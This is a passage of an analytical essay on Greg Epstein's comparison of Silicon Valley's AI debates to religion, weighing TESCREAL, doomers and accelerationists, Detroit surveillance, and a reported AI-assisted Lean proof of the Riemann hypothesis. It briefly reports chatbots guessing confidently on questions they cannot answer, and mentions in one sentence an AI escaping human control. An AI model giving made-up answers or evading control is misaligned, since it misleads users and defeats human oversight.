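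The evidence for grouping the two camps together is fairly good. Both want a civilisation that spreads across galaxies, and both talk of climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use all the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Verdon wants to maximise energy use and longtermists want to maximise moral value, often in the form of happy lives, but Torres thinks the two aims would lead to much the same future. Yudkowsky's institute began with the mission "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". Rob Bensinger, who works there, joked that "doomer" is the word for someone who is e/acc about everything except the most dangerous technologies.

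Torres doesn't add effective accelerationism to the acronym, because accelerationists and doomers are both variants of the whole bundle. Torres puts the two about an inch apart on an imaginary map five feet across. AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias and worker exploitation, is about three feet away.

Torres focuses on where the ideas came from and what future their holders want, while Epstein is more interested in how such ideas frighten, inspire and recruit people. Torres's argument is easier to check, because historians can trace who influenced whom and readers can compare the stated goals. Epstein's covers more people, but it is less clear whom it excludes. Torres, who once wrote alongside leading transhumanists and now claims to be an "ardent apostate", believes that any attempt to build the TESCREAL utopia will end in human extinction. Torres should arguably count as a believer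 too, if confidently prophesying doom makes Yudkowsky one.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands of AI's history that don't fit it. He also said that few scholars engage with it seriously because Gebru and Torres attack critics on social media. Torres replied that the concept is fairly new, that more people are using it, and that there is good reason to be upset about a powerful and often racist movement. This reply doesn't address Lazar's point about history. As Brennan notes, many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. They might simply enjoy the work or the pay. This is also a problem for Epstein, because he applies the word "religion" to Silicon Valley as a whole.

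### How much the camps disagree

Brennan thinks it is dishonest to put Andreessen in the same group as rationalists. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to transform the world about as much as the internet did. Many safety advocates expect AI either to kill everyone or to make people immortal and immensely rich. On this view, the camps disagree about both how powerful AI will be and whether it is dangerous.

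Brennan gives a rather different picture in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, saying that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will become very strange very quickly, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Someone who expects AI to be just another internet shouldn't also expect the future to become very strange very quickly.

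Andreessen's manifesto supports both descriptions. Fewer car crashes would be a modest improvement by Yudkowsky's standards, but a thousandfold increase in energy use would not. Verdon is easier to classify because he wants machine intelligence to fill the universe. Brennan's objection therefore applies better to Andreessen than to the founders of effective accelerationism.

Brennan also concedes much of Epstein's point. Brennan says many rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen because their views are so similar to his, just as Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran". Brennan has often been to Bay Area parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

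Andreessen, by contrast, uses religion as an insult. He attacked an AI-risk "cult" in June 2023, four months before he published a manifesto with a list of patron saints. On the day of the attack on Altman's home, he wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson. Yet he has also said that preventing AI that would save lives is a form of murder, and most people think force can be justified to stop a murder. By his own rule, Andreessen would be responsible if a reader of the manifesto attacked a regulator.

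## His agnostic alternative, and whether the religious comparison refutes anyone

Epstein doesn't want people to join either camp. He is an atheist about God but only an agnostic about tech, because he often can't tell whether a given product will do people much good. He writes that some of these technologies surely deserve faith in the secular sense, but that it can be very hard to know which ones. A tech agnostic therefore judges each claim separately. Someone could believe that AI will help find new drugs, doubt that it will end death, and be undecided about whether it will kill everyone.

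Epstein told Publishers Weekly that he used to think "agnostic" was a word for people who can't make up their minds, until he met the writer Lesley Hazleton, who considers not knowing a joyful thing. This part of the book convinced Graeff, who describes his own mixed feelings about tech as a choice rather than a cop-out.

### Reform and its critics

Epstein told Calcalist that people can't give up technology the way they give up drugs. He compares the task to recovery from an eating disorder, in which the patient still has to eat but needs a different approach to food. He calls the larger project a Reformation and has in mind people who stayed in their religions and were honest about what was wrong with them. His examples include Martin Luther King Jr., who changed American Christianity, and Rabbis for Human Rights, a group that works to protect Palestinians. Epstein closes the book with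 a manifesto calling for flatter hierarchies in tech and more honour for its heretics.

Reviewers have liked Epstein's diagnosis much better than his remedies. Gralla calls the remedies "bland, vague, and toothless" and complains that Epstein never explains how to flatten a hierarchy. He compares them to the 1960s hope that guitars at mass would help reform the Catholic Church. In *A Sermon Without a Congregation*, Pinto (2026) cites Gralla and largely agrees, adding that the historical Reformation lasted more than a century and led to wars that killed millions, which makes it an odd model for thoughtful change.

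That last criticism is a little unfair, since Epstein's models are King and the rabbis rather than Luther. Pinto also says that Epstein recommends reform instead of regulation, but Epstein wants both, and he also wants to break up the biggest companies. He didn't tell Hendrix which ones, or how. He has since described a gentler project. According to Ross, in *What It Means To Be Human*, he plans to bring religious, humanist and tech leaders together to discuss Silicon Valley's influence, with money from the Omidyar Network, a foundation backed by eBay's founder. Such meetings might change some minds but wouldn't force a company to do anything.

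### Is going slower neutral?

On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Epstein asked for more scepticism and, in most cases, "a willingness to go slower". Opposition to slowing down is central to accelerationism, while many doomers want a slowdown. He is therefore much closer to the doomers on the question that divides the two camps most sharply.

Agnosticism alone doesn't justify Epstein's preference for delay. If nobody knows whether AI will cure cancer or wipe out humanity, a delay might save lives or lead to deaths. An agnostic who prefers delay needs a further reason, such as that extinction is permanent, whereas humanity can survive a late cure. Doomers give that reason openly, while Epstein mostly talks about the harm tech is already doing.

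Epstein asks for guardrails, not the worldwide ban on advanced AI that Yudkowsky wants, so he isn't simply a doomer. He also wants to break up the largest companies, which doesn't fit neatly with either the doomer or the accelerationist position. Andreessen lists monopolies among his enemies, so an accelerationist might welcome several smaller rivals to Google, though perhaps not the regulator who created them. A doomer might well be alarmed, because ten companies racing to build superintelligence are harder to stop than three.

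### Detroit

Epstein's main example of present harm is Detroit, where he spent two days with the researcher Chris Gilliard. Epstein told Hendrix that thousands of cameras watch people across the city so that white suburbanites, who fled after the uprisings of the 1960s, can feel safe when they come in to shop or watch sports. He says nobody has tried to improve the city for the people who live there. This is why Gilliard thinks the tech apocalypse has already arrived for some people and not for others.

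Epstein also told Calcalist about the factory that once built the Model T, now an abandoned ruin. His interviewer suggested that the world has always been unequal, and that all this might be about power rather than technology. "That's true," Epstein said, adding that a few people now have unimaginable resources. He concedes a lot here, because a police chief can buy cameras without believing in the singularity or any other doctrine of Tech. The Detroit case also supports regulating surveillance much better than it supports going slower on AI, since the city could switch its cameras off without slowing down any AI company.

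Detroit shows why an agnostic might start with the present. Someone who can't tell which prophecies will come true can still be sure that there is a camera on the corner. But even a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would outweigh a great many certain harms, and Epstein admits that he doesn't know whether to believe in such a catastrophe.

Climate change is a better example for him. He told Publishers Weekly that the climate-policy scholar Leah Stokes had told him people already know how to get rid of 75 percent of emissions. If so, it would be a mistake to wait for AI to solve the problem, however good AI turns out to be.

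### A belief can look religious and be true

If astronomers discovered an asteroid on course for Earth, they would warn that the end was near, try to convert everyone and ask for enormous sums of money. They might quarrel bitterly over whether to deflect the asteroid or blow it up. They would look a lot like a sect, even though the asteroid really was coming.

Opponents of climate action already use the religious comparison in this way. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* notes that both AI camps are accused of being secular religions, and that the climate movement's enemies call its scientists fanatics. Epstein is very worried about the climate and would presumably tell those critics to look at the temperature records. The AI camps can fairly ask that their claims be judged on evidence too.

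Some critics treat the comparison as a refutation, or come close. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asks why people are betting the economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs". Maréchal describes the superintelligence that tech companies promise as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent, and calls the promise typical Silicon Valley hype. But an AI wouldn't need to be any of those things to put millions of people out of work or help someone build a weapon. The description makes the belief sound more religious than it has to be, which makes it easier to reject.

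Epstein uses the religious comparison more carefully. He told Hendrix that even devout people don't worship every god, and asked listeners to apply the doubt they have about some religions to tech. Used this way, the comparison is a reasonable prompt for scepticism, but it doesn't establish how sceptical to be or which claims to doubt most.

People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so perhaps anyone who hears a new prediction should start by giving it a low probability. In a reply to the EA Forum post *The AI Messiah*, one writer says that most people have heard many convincing arguments of a similar form turn out to be wrong, and so have learned not to trust an argument just because it convinces them. The writer calls this "epistemic learned helplessness" and considers it often wise, but thinks that people who take it too far stop trusting their own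 reasoning at all.

This seems about right. The record gives a starting estimate, which people should then raise or lower based on evidence about actual AI systems. The record is also less informative about extinction than about other prophecies, because if a prediction of extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to count it.

Epstein has another useful test, unrelated to religion, which is to be suspicious of any forecast that nobody can check. He complained to Hendrix that Ray Kurzweil always puts the singularity 10 or 20 years away, "never next month", so that nobody can check his progress. The complaint isn't quite fair to Kurzweil, who in 2005 gave 2045 as the date of the singularity and predicted human-level AI by 2029. Both dates can be checked, and 2029 is close.

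### Grand or grandiose

On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Barcay and Raskin pressed Epstein on this objection. When he described tech's talk of transforming all life as profoundly religious, Barcay replied that this didn't mean the believers were wrong, and he worried that they might be right. If people treat AI as a god that will do whatever it likes, they may forget that engineers have to design it well.

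Epstein granted that a chatbot able to pass for human in conversation was "pretty cool". But he said there wasn't enough evidence that AI would transform everything, and that much of the talk of such a transformation was myth or religion. Barcay replied that a claim can be grand without being distorted.

After the interview, Raskin said the conversation had felt "a little too dismissive" of what the technology can do, and Barcay agreed. Raskin thought the right question was where AI's promises stop being grand and become grandiose. Both hosts also wanted to avoid the opposite mistake, which Barcay described as telling oneself that "tomorrow will be the same as today". Their criticism deserves some weight because the Center exists largely to warn people about technology and has little reason to overstate what it can do.

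Epstein conceded that tech, unlike certain religions he could name, has a "non-zero chance" of actually causing an apocalypse. He added this to a list of resemblances, but it is a difference, and probably the most important one. Preachers can't bring about the Last Judgement, so if engineers could end the world, doomers have a reason to be afraid that most believers in an apocalypse lack. "Non-zero" is also a very weak claim, since it covers one chance in a billion, which governments would ignore, as well as one in three, which they should do almost anything to avoid.

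### What AI had done by late 2026

In 2024, Epstein supported his doubts by pointing to chatbots' mistakes. He said they "freely and frequently hallucinate garbage answers" and cited Google's Gemini, which had suggested glue to keep cheese from sliding off a pizza.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified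 it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Chatbots still make things up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly instead of declining to answer. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the firm reported rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and only 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These rates cover only the questions a model couldn't answer correctly, so a model that answered 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed on 59 percent of the other ten would give about six wrong answers. Still, a user who gets one of those six usually has no way to tell that it's wrong.

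The two results are consistent because Lean rejects a false step however confidently a model writes it. Nothing similar checks medical advice or a pizza recipe, so Epstein's warning about made-up answers still holds for most of what people ask chatbots, though some models guess far less than others.

The proof weakens his suggestion that talk of transformation belongs mostly to myth. An AI's mistake about pizza was never good evidence of what AI couldn't do, and it is worse evidence now. Barcay and Raskin were right to find him too dismissive. But the proof doesn't show that Kurzweil will live forever or that abundance will be shared, and it does nothing about surveillance cameras in Detroit. It also doesn't favour either camp, since a machine that can do this kind of mathematics is better placed both to cure diseases and to escape human control.

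### How scholars of religion use the comparison

Scholars of religion are mostly wary of using religious comparisons to discredit people. At a Christian festival in 2024, an audience member asked the anthropologist Beth Singler whether AI would lead to "fake religions". Singler questioned what the person meant by "fake". In *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, Singler and Eiviler (2025) explain that anthropologists learn not to judge whether a religion is fake. They recommend methodological agnosticism, studying what people believe and do while leaving aside whether the beliefs are true.

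This agnosticism differs from Epstein's. He wants people to find out which of tech's claims deserve belief, and he freely calls many of its ideas weird. But Singler and Eiviler share his interest in the two camps, and compare them to groups within some faiths, where some people work in the present and others await a coming age.

Singler has also studied people who say on social media that they feel "blessed by the algorithm", such as drivers who get good jobs from an app or musicians whose songs an algorithm recommends. Shoppers thank the "thrift gods" for cheap jeans in much the same way. But Singler and Eiviler point out that algorithms, unlike the thrift gods, really do affect people's lives, including who gets a loan or medical care. People may use religious words because they are facing something powerful that they don't understand, and in that case the words don't show that the power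 is imaginary.

In Brickell's *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Singler says that "religion" shouldn't be a dirty word, and that people who dismiss it lose whatever was good in thousands of years of thought about the same questions. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, makes a related point in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026). Van Geuns thinks that efforts to rescue dupes usually hide more than they reveal, and calls the phrase "secular religion" "not a gotcha but a guidepost". Scholars can use it to see where to look when people expect miracles from a new age. Among other things, van Geuns finds a story in which everything humans have written becomes scaffolding for an intelligence that companies own and rent out by subscription. This is a useful observation about power whether or not the intelligence works.

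The comparison might also matter in politics. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) draws on public reason, the idea that people in a democracy should defend laws with reasons that citizens of other faiths could accept. If arguments about AI policy rest on a creed that most citizens don't share, they may lack legitimacy even if the creed is true. A senator who voted against AI regulation to follow the "will of the universe", as the founders of effective accelerationism recommend, would fail this test. One who voted the same way because AI could prevent car crashes would pass, and so would one who voted for a ban because AI might kill everyone. People of any faith can see why those predictions would matter, even if they dispute them.
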